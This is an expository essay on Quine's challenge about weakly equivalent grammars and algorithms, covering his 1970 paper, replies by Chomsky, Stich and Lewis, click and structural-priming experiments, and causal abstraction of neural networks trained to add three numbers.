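# Quine's challenge about equivalent grammars, and whether causal abstraction of neural networks answers it

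## Grammars, algorithms and networks that give the same outputs

Two sets of grammatical rules can generate exactly the same sentences while grouping the words inside them differently. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), the philosopher W. V. Quine asked what could show that a speaker follows one set and not the other. The same difficulty arises for any system whose outputs are easier to observe than its workings, including artificial neural networks. Researchers want to know which algorithm a trained network carries out, but several algorithms may give the same answers as the network. One of their methods, causal abstraction, compares a proposed algorithm with a network by changing matching parts of both and checking whether the results still agree.

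### Rules and trees

A generative grammar is a finite set of rules that determines which strings of words are sentences of a language. "Generate" here means something close to "define". As Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, warn their readers, the word has a different sense when people talk about language models generating text. The linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Three Models for the Description of Language*, a paper of 1956, described a grammar as a device that produces every sentence of a language and nothing else. One of his examples has five rules, each an instruction to replace the symbol on the left with whatever stands on the right (NP is short for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase):

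```
Sentence → NP VP
VP → Verb NP
NP → the man
NP → the book
Verb → took
```

Starting with "Sentence" and replacing symbols until only words remain can produce four sentences, including "the man took the book" and "the book took the man". A grammar can generate more than a finite list of sentences through recursion, which means that the replacements starting from a symbol can produce the same symbol again. Adding the rule Sentence → if Sentence then Sentence gives six rules that generate infinitely many sentences, because every "if … then …" sentence can contain another.

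The rules also give each sentence a structure. A record of which symbol was replaced by what forms a tree, called a constituent tree or parse tree. In the tree for Chomsky's sentence, "took" and "the book" are grouped under VP, and that unit then joins "the man". A constituent is a group of words that the grammar treats as a unit, so "took the book" is a constituent and "man took" is not. Evidence for such groups comes from where they can occur. Jurafsky and Martin's example is "three parties from Brooklyn", which can stand before a verb like "arrive", as "they" can, while "from" alone cannot. Many familiar phrases are not constituents, such as the song title *Because the Night*, another of their examples.

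A tree records how the words of a sentence are grouped, but not the order in which the grammar's rules were applied. Chomsky gave two derivations of "the man took the book", one that fills in the subject first and one that starts with the verb phrase, and counted them as equivalent because they produce the same tree. A grammar therefore fixes which groups a sentence contains, but leaves open the steps a person or program would use to find them.

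### Same sentences, different trees

The problem arises even in a language with only one word, *a*, whose sentences are a, aa, aaa and so on. Here are two grammars for it. The vertical bar separates alternatives, so each line holds two rules.

```
Left grammar:    S → S a | a
Right grammar:   S → a S | a
```

In the left grammar, each use of the rule S → S a adds one *a* and keeps one S in play, and the rule S → a ends the process. To get a string of *n* letters one uses the recursive rule *n* − 1 times and the ending rule once. The right grammar works by the same count, except that the S sits on the other side. So both grammars generate every string of one or more *a*'s, and neither generates anything else. For three letters the steps are:

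```
Left grammar:    S ⇒ S a ⇒ S a a ⇒ a a a
Right grammar:   S ⇒ a S ⇒ a a S ⇒ a a a
```

The last line of each derivation is identical, but the trees are not. If one leaves out the brackets around single letters, the left grammar brackets the string as `[[a a] a]` and the right grammar brackets it as `[a [a a]]`. The first two letters form a constituent in one analysis, the last two in the other. (A grammar with the rules S → S S | a also generates this language, and it allows both trees for aaa.)

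Quine calls such pairs of grammars extensionally equivalent because they generate exactly the same set of sentences, whatever structure they assign to them. Jurafsky and Martin call two grammars strongly equivalent if they generate the same strings and assign each string the same structure, apart from the names of the symbols, and weakly equivalent if they generate the same strings but differ in structure. The left and right grammars are only weakly equivalent because they assign different trees to the same strings.

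Grammars for natural languages can also generate the same sentences while grouping the words differently. Jurafsky and Martin show how to turn any context-free grammar (one whose rules each replace a single symbol, regardless of its neighbours) into an extensionally equivalent grammar in which no symbol branches into more than two parts. For example, the rule VP → Verb NP PP, where PP stands for a prepositional phrase, divides "leave Boston in the morning" into three parts on one level. Their method splits this rule in two by adding a new symbol X. The rules VP → Verb X and X → NP PP make "Boston in the morning" a unit. Splitting the original rule instead into VP → X PP and X → Verb NP makes "leave Boston" a unit. All three grammars generate the same sentences.

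Working linguists also face this choice. The Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with hand-corrected trees, contains about 4,500 rules for verb phrases, including one for a verb phrase with a single prepositional phrase after the object, another for two, another for three, and so on. Jurafsky and Martin point out that two rules would cover that whole series if the second let any verb phrase take a further prepositional phrase. The two rules generate the same sentences but give them nested trees instead of flat ones.

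Linguists care which trees a grammar assigns because trees bear on meaning. "Old men and women" has two bracketings, and in one of them only the men are old. Chomsky (1965) required a fully adequate grammar to give each sentence a structural description that indicates how an ideal speaker-hearer understands it. Meaning might then settle which tree is right, and it does distinguish the two trees for "old men and women". It doesn't help with strings of *a*'s, which mean nothing. Even where there is meaning, a tree yields an interpretation only together with rules for combining the meanings of the parts. Someone who changes the tree may be able to change those rules to keep the same interpretation, which is easier to see in arithmetic than in English.

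### Same answers, different algorithms

A mathematical function pairs each input with an output. An algorithm is a procedure for computing the output from the input, and a single function usually has many. For example, one way to compute the sum of three numbers is the left-first algorithm, which adds the first two numbers and then the third. For 8, 3, 2 it computes 8 + 3 = 11 and then 11 + 2 = 13. The right-first algorithm adds the last two numbers first, so it computes 3 + 2 = 5 and then 8 + 5 = 13. Because (x + y) + z equals x + (y + z) for all numbers, the two algorithms give the same output for every input. They differ only in the intermediate variable, the quantity that an algorithm computes between input and output.

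| Input | Left-first holds | Right-first holds | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 2 | 11 | 5 | 13 |
| 7, 4, 2 | 11 | 6 | 13 |
| 8, 4, 1 | 12 | 5 | 13 |

The table's columns also show which inputs each algorithm groups together. Left-first reaches 11 from both 8 + 3 and 7 + 4, and from then on it can't distinguish them. Right-first still keeps those two inputs apart, but it reaches 5 from both 3 + 2 and 4 + 1. So the algorithms carry forward different information, which the final column doesn't show. Altering the intermediate sum partway through would reveal the difference, but that requires access to more than the outputs.

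Outputs can sometimes reveal how a procedure groups numbers. With subtraction instead of addition, 8 − 3 − 2 is 3 if grouped from the left, (8 − 3) − 2, and 7 if grouped from the right, 8 − (3 − 2), so a single output rules out one of these procedures. But a procedure can still start with the last two numbers and get 3 if it adds them: 3 + 2 = 5, and 8 − 5 = 3. This works for every input, because (x − y) − z always equals x − (y + z). An observer who knows that the system can only subtract can therefore learn the grouping from its outputs, but without that knowledge the outputs leave the grouping undetermined, as they did with addition.

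*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) studies the addition of three numbers from 1 to 10. Besides left-first and right-first, it considers an algorithm that adds the first and third numbers before the second, and one that sums all three in a single step. It also notes that any task has infinitely many algorithms, since one can always insert useless steps, such as adding 1 and then subtracting it. Simplicity is a reason to discard these padded versions, but not to prefer left-first to right-first, since both use exactly two additions.

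The notion of a "different algorithm" may not be clear. Two functions are the same if they pair the same inputs with the same outputs, but algorithms have no such simple test. In *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that algorithms can't be defined as classes of equivalent programs, because no suitable equivalence relation exists. If they are right, some disputes over whether two programs share an algorithm may have no answer. The addition example is a clear case of different algorithms, at least if intermediate values count for anything. Left-first and right-first hold different numbers whenever the first and third inputs differ, which happens for 900 of the 1,000 possible inputs when the numbers run from 1 to 10.

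### Networks as calculating systems

A neural network is a long calculation made of many small ones, done by units arranged in layers. In the simplest kind of network, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by factors called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total, and passes the result to the next layer. The units' results for a particular input are called activations. Training adjusts the weights automatically, a little at a time, until the outputs match a set of examples. After that the weights stay constant, while the activations change with every input. Because the network runs on a computer, anyone with access to it can read the activations during a run, overwrite them, and let the calculation continue. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example with two intermediate activations.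 On the input 0, 1 they are −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is −1.2. Changing the first to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which flips the network's answer from false to true because outputs above zero count as true.

A person wrote the steps a pocket calculator follows and could look them up, but a trained network has no such record because no one chose its weights one by one. Pîslar and colleagues took GPT-2 small, an early language model with twelve layers, and trained it further until it added three numbers perfectly. The input, written as X+Y+Z=, consists of six pieces of text, and each layer passes on 768 numbers for each piece. That makes 4,608 numbers after each layer, none of them with a label such as "sum of the first two". A perfect score shows which function the network computes on this task, but it is equally good evidence for left-first, right-first and every other correct algorithm,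 so it doesn't favor any of them.

We can inspect the inside of a network. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) also use a network that adds three numbers as their first illustration. They stress that networks are closed and controlled systems, so the usual obstacle to finding causes, that some are hidden, does not arise. They think the hard part is finding the simple pattern among many irrelevant details. A speaker's brain cannot be inspected nearly as fully, so if the question about grammars has an answer of the same kind, it ought to be easier to find in a network.

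Someone might reply that there is no fact about which grammar or algorithm a system uses. On this view, a grammar describes a set of sentences, an algorithm describes a function, and two descriptions that fit equally well are equally correct. Anyone who claims that the left grammar or left-first addition is the right description must explain what further fact makes it right, given that both descriptions correctly predict the system's output on every input.

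## Quine's challenge of 1970

Quine challenged Chomsky and his followers, who held that when two grammars generate the same sentences, one could be right about a speaker and the other wrong, even if the speaker had never heard of either. He asked what it meant for one grammar to be right and how anyone could find out, though he did not call the claim false. He began with a case in which both questions are easy to answer.

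### The Danish schoolboys

In the journal *Synthese*, Quine asked readers to imagine two systems of English grammar, an old-fashioned one that draws on the Latin grammarians and a streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Both generate exactly the same sentences. In his example, boys at one school in Denmark learn English from the Latinate system and boys at another learn it from Jespersen's, and in the end they all sound alike.

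A rule fits behaviour whenever it describes that behaviour truly, so both systems fit the speech of all the boys. Quine wrote that guiding is "a matter of cause and effect", and he held that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. By that standard each system guides half the boys. Both systems also fit the speech of native English speakers, and Quine thought this was enough to make both correct. But neither guides native speakers, apart from a few rules that intrude from school.

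| Speakers | Latinate grammar | Jespersen's grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Boys at the first school | fits and guides | fits |
| Boys at the second school | fits | fits and guides |
| Native speakers | fits | fits |

Chomsky held that native speakers follow rules they cannot state, and that the grammarian has to find those rules, not just any set that "fits" because it has the same output. Quine did not object to unconscious conformity as such. An English speaker conforms to every grammar that generates the right sentences, just as a falling stone conforms to the law of falling bodies. But this kind of conformity gives no reason to choose one of those grammars over the others.

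Quine also accepted that speakers have some recursive habit of mind, since nobody learns an infinite number of sentences one at a time. The linguist Paul Postal had written that to claim there are linguistic rules is to claim only this, and Quine thought "claim" was a strange word for something so uncontroversial. The controversial idea was that speakers unconsciously prefer one system of unconscious rules to another that generates the same sentences. If they do, grammarians are not free to choose their own trees, and a grammar can generate all the right sentences but assign them the wrong trees.

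### The dilemma about simplicity

Quine argued that the doctrine of unconscious rules gains no support from the likely complexity of rival grammars. A grammar that is very different from the obvious one, yet generates the same sentences, is likely to be hopelessly complicated, so perhaps speakers who agree on the sentences also share the rules. But if every rival is unwieldy, grammarians can choose the simplest grammar that generates the right sentences, as they always have, without any doctrine about the speaker's mind. If manageable rivals do exist, the doctrine has substantial content, but simplicity doesn't single out a grammar, and the doctrine's defenders need other evidence.

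Quine expected manageable rival grammars to exist because mathematicians often find quite different sets of axioms for the same theory. He admitted that his own example, Jespersen's grammar and the old textbooks, did not strictly qualify, because the two disagree about some sentences. Jurafsky and Martin's two ways of splitting a verb-phrase rule are a better example, because they produce grammars that are exactly equivalent and equally short.

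The case of unwieldy rival grammars is less clear than Quine made it. He was thinking of simplicity for someone writing a grammar on paper, which may differ from simplicity for a brain. Even if the only alternative to the obvious grammar were ten times as long, children might end up with it through some accident of how they learn. Whether they did would be a question of fact, though a grammarian who only wanted to generate the right sentences could ignore it.

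Quine also pointed out that grammarians have no behavioural test for which strings are "the right sentences". They can count what they overhear, at least provisionally, and whatever a native informant accepts without bewilderment. But a string that bewilders informants may still be a sentence. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's example "This stone is thinking about Vienna" would strike most informants as bizarre, yet grammarians traditionally accept such sentences. In practice, they look for the simplest rules that include the confirmed sentences and exclude the really bizarre strings, and they occasionally reject a string that someone actually said. Two grammars may therefore account equally well for what speakers say and still disagree about odd cases. Quine's challenge concerns grammars that agree about the odd cases too.

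### AB and C, or A and BC

Quine illustrated the problem with a sentence ABC. One grammar says its immediate constituents are AB and C, while an extensionally equivalent grammar says they are A and BC. In Chomsky's sentence "the man took the book", the first grammar groups "the man took" together and the second groups "took the book" together. Quine asked how one could find out which of the two grammars speakers tacitly follow, if they follow one of them.

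Quine argued that asking speakers which constituents are real leads to "an oddly warped circle". He let the language be English, so that nobody could blame a bad translation, and held that the essential problem remains because "we do not really understand our own English question". The grammarian is looking for a test of what to count as a real constituent, and speakers would have to answer that same question themselves.

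Quine found the same circularity outside grammar. The psychologist S. S. Stevens spent years asking people whether one sound was twice as loud as another, or half again as high. Their answers varied in a regular way with the physical measurements. Quine accepted the regularity but could not tell what explained it. The subjects might all have misjudged physical volume in the same way. They might have shared both an experience of loudness and a meaning for "twice as loud". Or their experiences might have differed, but differences in how they used the words might have compensated. Similarly, if most English speakers said that "took the book" is a unit, they might be reporting the structure they use, what they take "unit" to mean, or what a teacher once told them.

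The argument is strong against anyone who defines real constituents as those that speakers call real, but weaker against someone who treats speakers' answers as data. Quine himself granted that an investigation that finds uniformities "has a claim to attention", however odd it is. In a paper of that period, the philosopher Stephen Stich argued for using speakers' judgements in this way. He held that a grammar should entail that expressions have the grammatical properties speakers judge them to have, and that grammarians can also draw on unreflective speech, pronunciation and much else. Speakers then don't need to understand "constituent" as the theorist does, because their answers are data for the theory to explain. Quine could still ask what the theory attributes to speakers beyond a tendency to give those answers.

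Quine also described an experiment that avoids the circle. Leo Apostel and colleagues in Geneva were studying analytic sentences, which are supposed to be true because of their meaning alone. They gave people several untitled lists, one of which held only sentences that the experimenters considered analytic, and asked them to sort further sentences into the lists. If people sorted the new analytic sentences correctly, they would show a sense of what such sentences have in common, although nobody had mentioned analyticity. The reported outcome was indecisive at best. Although Quine did not suggest it, one could run the same kind of test with groups of words, where one list holds only those that a particular grammar counts as constituents. This test would at least not ask speakers to interpret the grammarian's vocabulary.

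### What Quine would accept as evidence

Quine argued that if it makes sense to say that one of two equivalent grammars implicitly guides a speaker, this sense must "link up somehow" with the speaker's dispositions, or standing tendencies, to behave in observable ways in observable circumstances. The disposition to accept some strings as sentences and reject others can't distinguish equivalent grammars, because they agree on every string. Quine suggested looking at which transformations and inferences speakers make or accept. In the linguistics of the time, a transformation turned one sentence structure into another, for example an active sentence into a passive one.

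He gave no example of how this would work. English speakers accept "He said he would take the book, and take the book he did", in which "take the book" has moved to the front as a block, as if the verb and its object were a constituent. Their acceptance alone can't be used to choose between extensionally equivalent grammars, because each must generate the sentence, if necessary by a special rule for a string of words that it does not treat as a unit. Their tendency to treat the sentence as a rearrangement of "he did take the book" might be, but only if we assume that transformations move whole constituents. Many linguists would find that assumption reasonable, but it is an assumption about how speakers work, much like the assumption in the arithmetic example that a system can only subtract.

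Inferences raise a similar problem. They can show how a speaker has grouped "old men and women", but with "the man took the book" both groupings can support the same inferences, given suitable rules for combining meanings. Quine's two kinds of disposition can therefore each be evidence about trees, but only with a further premise about how trees relate to what speakers do.

Chomsky distrusted the notion of a disposition to speak. He pointed out that the probability of his uttering a particular English sentence is indistinguishable, on empirical grounds, from the probability of his uttering a particular Japanese one. Quine answered that a disposition has to be defined relative to circumstances. Solubility would also be a useless notion if it meant the probability of dissolving, with no mention of water. For speech, he had in mind a circumstance in which someone offers the speaker a sentence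 and notes whether the speaker assents, dissents, is undecided or is baffled.

Quine's interest in dispositions was compatible with studying what goes on inside the speaker. In *Replies*, a response to his critics, Quine (1968) had described a disposition as "a hypothetical state of the internal mechanism". He had also welcomed any innate mechanisms for language, however elaborate, that Chomsky could make intelligible and plausible. He wanted a clear account of how a difference in the mechanism would show itself.

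Quine thought grammarians could meanwhile keep using trees. In "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald", the words "Plato was bald" are adjacent but do not form a unit, since the bald man is Plato's teacher. The philosopher Peter Geach had used this example to argue that a grammar must separate the proper components of a sentence from the spurious ones. Quine agreed that marking them is valuable, because rules for building further sentences are easier to state in terms of the trees of earlier ones. He thought this was a strong argument for trees, and it requires no claim about which grammar speakers tacitly prefer. He defended deep structure, the underlying form from which transformations derive a sentence, on the same grounds, and allowed that different deep structures might suit different grammatical purposes.

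He also allowed that Chomsky might be right. He wrote that inquiry "could, I suppose, convince us" that a system of rules is implicit in the native mind in a way that an extensionally equivalent system is not. He thought this would depend in part on clearer criteria.

### Evidence for a rule and the fact of following it

Quine sometimes expressed a worry about evidence, as when he asked how we find out which analysis is right. On an evidential reading, his challenge is to say what observations would favour one grammar over an equivalent one. He also expressed a worry about meaning, as when he remarked that we do not understand our own question about constituents. On a constitutive reading, his challenge is to say what fact would make it true that a speaker follows one grammar and not the other.

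An answer to one challenge need not answer the other. Someone might propose that a speaker follows the left grammar for the language of *a*'s if a mechanism in the speaker's brain builds left-branching trees. This would specify what the fact is, whether or not anyone can detect the mechanism. Conversely, a sorting experiment might give very uniform results, like Stevens's, without making clear what they were evidence of.

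Early readers took the challenge in different ways. Stich (1972), in *Grammar, Psychology, and Indeterminacy*, summed it up as the charge that the grammarian "does not know what he is talking about". He replied with an account of what grammarians claim when they call an expression grammatical, or a noun phrase, which responds, at least in the first instance, to the constitutive challenge. Martin and Smith (1974), in *On the Nature and Relevance of Indeterminacy*, separated three theses that Quine's readers often conflated. The first is that all possible evidence supports several translations of a language equally well, the second that a translation is correct only relative to a chosen manual, and the third that there is nothing for a translation to be right or wrong about. They pointed out that the first does not entail the second, since a realist could hold that the facts are definite but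 unknowable.

Martin and Smith also credited Quine with parallel theses about syntactic structure, citing his 1970 paper on grammar. This seems too strong in one respect. Quine allows in that paper that inquiry might reveal which rules are implicit in speakers' minds, which he would hardly do if he had concluded that there is no syntactic structure to be right or wrong about. He demands criteria and suspects that nobody will supply them, but he does not argue that they are impossible.

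Quine had a reason for not separating evidence from meaning. If a claim about implicit rules makes sense only through its link with observable dispositions, then a supposed difference between rules that could never show in any disposition is not a real difference. Readers who reject this condition can believe in facts about tacit rules that no behaviour reveals, but they still have to say what kind of facts these are.

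### Causes that a speaker cannot state

One way to answer the constitutive challenge is to appeal to cause and effect, as Quine had already done to explain guiding. On this approach, a rule guides speakers if it, or some state corresponding to it, helps to produce what they say. Gareth Evans's 1981 answer starts from a similar idea. Quine blocked the approach for native speakers by adding that a person must know a guiding rule and be able to state it. But causing behaviour and being able to state a rule do not always go together, even among the Danish boys.

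A boy who learned English from Jespersen's system may, thirty years later, speak it fluently without being able to recall a single rule. By Quine's definition the system no longer guides him. Yet the habits he formed by practising its rules may still produce his sentences, and the way he builds them may not have changed when he forgot the last rule. Conversely, a native speaker may be able to recite a rule from school but never use it in conversation, and a schoolboy who can still state all the rules he learned may already be speaking from habit. Finding out whether the rules still affect his speech would take the same kind of causal evidence that Quine demanded of Chomsky.

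Machines are an even clearer example of how a procedure can operate without being stated. Suppose one pocket calculator adds three numbers by starting with the left two, and another starts with the right two. Neither could state its procedure, but the difference between them would clearly be causal. That difference could also meet Quine's condition about dispositions, since the calculators would generally respond differently if someone changed the stored intermediate sum. Quine's own example of a circumstance was a questionnaire, but his phrase "observable circumstances" does not exclude tampering with the mechanism.

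So it is hard to defend the view that speakers are guided only by rules they can state. Quine called his distinction "flat-footed", and he may have wanted only a clear case to contrast with the unclear one. But dropping the requirement that speakers be able to state their rules does not answer his challenge. An engineer can say which part of a calculator holds the intermediate sum, whereas in 1970 nobody could say which state of a speaker would correspond to a rule such as VP → Verb NP, or how to recognise it.

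### Grammar and the indeterminacy of translation

Quine was already famous for another thesis about rival descriptions of speakers, the indeterminacy of translation. It holds that two manuals for translating a foreign language could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and yet give incompatible translations of some sentences. *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (Quine, 1970), a second paper from the same year, argues for this thesis by way of physics. Suppose that physical theories A and B contradict each other but agree with all possible observations, and that we adopt A and then have to translate a foreign physicist. If we can translate the physicist as believing either theory with only moderate awkwardness, new experiments cannot show which one the physicist believes, because A and B predict the same results. Asking the physicist doesn't help, because the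 answers also need translating.

Both arguments begin with rival descriptions that fit the same behaviour, and in both simplicity may not settle the choice, but Quine drew different conclusions from them. He wrote that the problem of translation is "not one of hidden facts" that brain physiology might uncover, and in his earlier reply to Chomsky he had claimed that the indeterminacy would survive even the whole truth about nature. This is a stronger claim than underdetermination, because it means that no fact makes one translation correct, rather than that the evidence fails to show which one is. Quine said only that no one had yet explained what would settle the choice between grammars, not that all possible evidence leaves it open or that nothing makes one choice correct.

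According to the philosopher Alexander George in *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014), Quine thought that a clear hypothesis about hidden processes in nature is either true or false, even if observation never settles which. He saw hypotheses about what another person's words refer to differently. Such a hypothesis means only that a certain way of matching the person's words with ours fits the observable behaviour, so if two ways fit equally well, there is no further fact about which is right. A claim about tacit rules could be of either kind. If it describes a mechanism in the speaker, it is true or false by Quine's own standards, however hard it is to test. If it is only a convenient way of assigning trees to the speaker's sentences, an equally convenient rival is just as correct.

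In the paper on translation, Quine warned those who favour the mechanism that it is reasonable to expect a distinct physical mechanism behind every genuinely distinct mental state, but another matter to expect one behind every distinction we can phrase in mental language. He was discussing beliefs, but the warning applies equally to trees. Two trees may look different on paper even if speakers could not differ in a matching way.

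Translation also directly affects the evidence about grammar. Suppose a linguist reports that every language examined so far has subjects and predicates. Quine asked whether the linguist had discovered this or had produced the result by translating those languages into English and labelling whatever corresponded to the English subject and predicate. He thought nobody could tell without an independent behavioural test for being a subject.

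Quine's challenge about grammars does not depend on his thesis that translation is indeterminate. It requires only two grammars that generate the same sentences but assign them different trees. Quine himself became more cautious about the thesis for whole sentences, and in some late work he called it a "conjecture", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*.

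## Replies from linguistics and psychology in the 1970s

Chomsky accepted that speakers' judgements about sentences can leave the choice between two grammars open, but he denied that this made linguistics special. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), he replied that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence. When two physical theories fit all the observations so far, physicists look for an observation that would separate them, rather than concluding that there is no fact about which is true. Chomsky thought linguists should treat the question of whether ABC divides into AB and C or into A and BC as a case of ordinary underdetermination.

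### Grammar as a mental organ

This reply assumes that a speaker has something that a grammar can be right or wrong about. In *Rules and representations*, Chomsky (1980) described it as a "mental organ", a structure of rules and representations that grows from an innate endowment along a largely fixed course. Asking which grammar a speaker has is then like asking how an eye is built. Because philosophers objected to saying that people know rules they can't state, he was willing to say that people "cognize" them. According to a review of the book in the New York Review of Books, cognizing a grammar is a physiological state that shows itself in behaviour but isn't defined by it. So Chomsky could agree with Quine that a tacit rule should make some observable difference, while denying that any particular behaviour is part of what it means to say that a speaker has the rule.

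Chomsky compared linguists to astronomers who infer the reactions inside the sun from light that leaves its outer layers. Once the astronomers have a well-supported theory, it would be odd to ask whether the reactions also have "physical reality". He thought it equally odd to ask whether a well-supported grammar also has "psychological reality". In his view, judgements about sentences and reaction times are both evidence about the mind, so there are not two kinds of evidence, one showing that a grammar describes the sentences and the other showing that it is in the mind.

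Comparing grammars to theories of the sun's core helps Chomsky only if the rival theories make different predictions. Two theories of the sun's core may predict the same light but different numbers of neutrinos, particles that escape from the core directly. Equivalent grammars make the same predictions until someone adds a theory of how speakers use a grammar to talk and listen. Chomsky expected such theories to come, but in the 1970s they were more speculative than the grammars they were supposed to test.

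He also had a source of evidence that Quine had not considered in his example. If all children start with the same innate limits on possible grammars, facts about Japanese can count against a grammar of English. Suppose many languages give clear evidence that a verb forms a unit with its object, and none gives clear evidence that it forms one with its subject. That would favour treating "took the book" rather than "the man took" as a unit in English, even if evidence from English alone left the question open. The argument works only if children do share these innate limits and the uniformity across languages is not a product of how linguists translate.

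### Stich and Lewis

In *Grammar, Psychology, and Indeterminacy*, Stich answered Quine by treating a grammar as a theory of speakers' judgements. This makes grammar respectable but weakens its link with the mind. If a grammar is correct because it entails the right judgements, any other grammar that entails the same judgements is equally correct. Stich thought that even if children do acquire a set of rules, there is no reason to suppose they are the rules in the linguist's grammar. His account can still favour one syntactic tree over another. If speakers judge that "took the book" is a unit, a grammar that does not treat it as one is wrong, whatever rules speakers have in their heads.

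Chomsky and the philosopher Jerrold Katz replied in *What the linguist is talking about* (1974). They held that Stich had found only the gap between evidence and theory that exists in every science. They argued that if a set of rules is part of the best explanation of what speakers judge and how children learn, linguists have the usual scientific reason to believe in those rules. Slezak (2007) calls this objection to the psychological reality of grammars the most persistent one that generative linguistics has faced, and traces it from Quine and Stich to the philosopher John Searle in 1980.

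The appeal to the best explanation also has trouble choosing between equivalent procedures. Johnson and Lepore, in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence* (2004), describe a version that the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed in 1968. Suppose a machine simulates a person's behaviour "optimally", and we can describe the states that produce its behaviour as a series of instructions. Fodor argued that since similar effects usually have similar causes, we may infer that the person tacitly follows the same instructions. But people have produced only a finite amount of behaviour, and there are infinitely many ways to produce it. For example, a left-first calculator and a right-first calculator both perfectly simulate someone who adds three numbers. Johnson and Lepore conclude that "optimal" needs further criteria, and that stating them is almost as hard as saying what makes any theory a good one.

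Another reply was to trust speakers' judgements about syntax. In *Linguistics is not Psychology*, the philosopher Michael Devitt attributes to Chomsky the view that speakers derive these judgements from the rules they represent, so that the judgements are "the voice of competence". If this were right, asking speakers about constituents would be much less circular than Quine thought. But the view assumes that speakers represent the rules, which is the point in dispute.

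In *Languages and Language*, published in Gunderson's collection *Language, mind, and knowledge* (1975), David Lewis wrote that he knew of "no promising way to make objective sense" of the claim that a population uses one grammar and not another that generates the same language. He treated a language as a function that pairs strings with meanings, so two grammars for the same language agree on both. He argued that a population uses a language if its members have a convention of being truthful in it and of trusting others to be truthful. Such a convention can single out a language but not a grammar, because people who are truthful in a language are truthful in it whichever grammar one uses to define it.

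Lewis was willing to consider the scientific hypothesis that everyone who uses a language represents a grammar internally. But he objected to making this part of what "using a language" means, since people might use a language without representing a grammar.

*'I' before 'E'* (2012), a post on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language, defends Chomsky's side against Lewis by describing two ways to compute the same function. A machine can subtract 1 from x and drop any minus sign, or it can compute x² − 2x + 1 and take the positive square root. For x = 4, the first gives 3 and the second gives the square root of 9, also 3. The results agree for every x, yet it plainly makes sense to say that a machine uses one procedure and not the other. The post concludes that we should start with procedures, because children acquire procedures and the set of sentences is a by-product.

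The post also uses the sentence "Was the guest who fed waffles fed the parking meter?" It can mean "Did someone feed the guest the parking meter?" but not "Did the guest who was fed waffles feed the parking meter?" Lewis can define English as a set of sentence-meaning pairs that doesn't pair this sentence with the second meaning, but this doesn't explain why children never acquire the larger set. A restriction on the procedures they can learn might explain it. This is a good reason to believe in some procedure, but not to prefer one of two procedures that both exclude the second meaning.

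Lewis and his critics may both be right, because Lewis was asking about populations. Quine's Danish boys would share a language, and a convention of truthfulness in it, even if half of them used one grammar and half the other. The population as a whole would then have no single grammar, but there could still be a fact about which grammar each boy used.

### Where listeners hear a click

Psychologists had meanwhile begun to look for evidence other than judgements about grammar. In 1965 Fodor and the psychologist Thomas Bever played people a recorded sentence in one ear and a short click in the other. The listeners wrote down the sentence and marked where they had heard the click. People often place the click some way from its true position. Fodor and Bever reasoned that if listeners group words into units as they hear them, a unit should resist interruption, and a click inside it should seem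 to come nearer its edge. They found that errors did tend towards the main boundary in the sentence, and that listeners were most accurate about clicks at that boundary.

Speakers often pause or change pitch at such boundaries, so the sound alone might have explained the result. Merrill Garrett, Bever and Fodor addressed this in 1966 with pairs of sentences that end in the same words:

- In her hope of marrying Anna was surely impractical.
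- Your hope of marrying Anna was surely impractical.

The main break comes before "Anna" in the first sentence and after "Anna" in the second. The experimenters spliced tape to make the shared words acoustically identical. Listeners still tended to misplace the click towards the main break in the sentence they had heard. Since the sound around the click was the same, they had to be using the sentence's structure.

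The click experiments are impressive evidence that listeners divide sentences into parts, but they don't separate rival grammars, because any sensible grammar of English puts the breaks in the same places. A test of Quine's example would have to find a break inside a simple sentence such as "the man took the book". Bever, James Lackner and Robert Kirk reported in 1969 that listeners misplaced clicks towards the boundaries between clauses, while phrase boundaries within a clause had no significant effect. If so, the method can't show whether "the man took" or "took the book" is a unit, because both lie inside one clause. In 1972 Paul Chapin and colleagues reported that listeners misplaced clicks towards major phrase boundaries even when these weren't clause boundaries. If they were right, click experiments could in principle support the usual grouping, with the break after "the man".

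Other psychologists doubted that the effect had to do with hearing. Arthur Reber and John Anderson argued in 1970 that much of it was response bias, a habit of guessing certain positions when unsure. Listeners also favoured certain positions when they were told to expect very faint clicks but the recording had none. This is a serious problem for the claim that constituents are the units of perception, but less so for the claim that listeners represent constituents at all, since someone who guesses that a click came at a boundary must still be sensitive to the boundary.

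According to *Chomsky 1992 (part 2)*, a commentary on his later work, Chomsky considered the other evidence about phrase boundaries much more compelling than clicks, but allowed that clicks might help where that evidence was indecisive. Experimenters have to check the method on clear cases first, and they would have blamed the experiment if clicks had seemed to move to the middle of "Anna".

### Repeating a structure

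Structural priming is the tendency to reuse the structure of a recent sentence. In 1986 the psychologist Kathryn Bock asked people to repeat sentences and describe pictures, in what they thought was a memory test. Some repeated "A rock star sold some cocaine to an undercover agent", others "A rock star sold an undercover agent some cocaine". When they then described an unrelated picture of someone giving something to someone, they tended to use the form they had just repeated. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 73 articles, Kyle Mahowald and colleagues estimated that people who would otherwise choose a structure half the time choose it about 63 per cent of the time after a sentence that uses it, and about 77 per cent if the two sentences also share a key word, such as the verb.

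In their review *An Experimental Approach to Linguistic Representation* (2017), Holly Branigan and Martin Pickering argue that priming is better evidence about structure than judgements are. If one sentence primes another, and no shared words or meanings could explain the effect, the speaker's mind must represent something the two sentences have in common. The speaker doesn't have to understand the word "constituent", so the method avoids Quine's circle.

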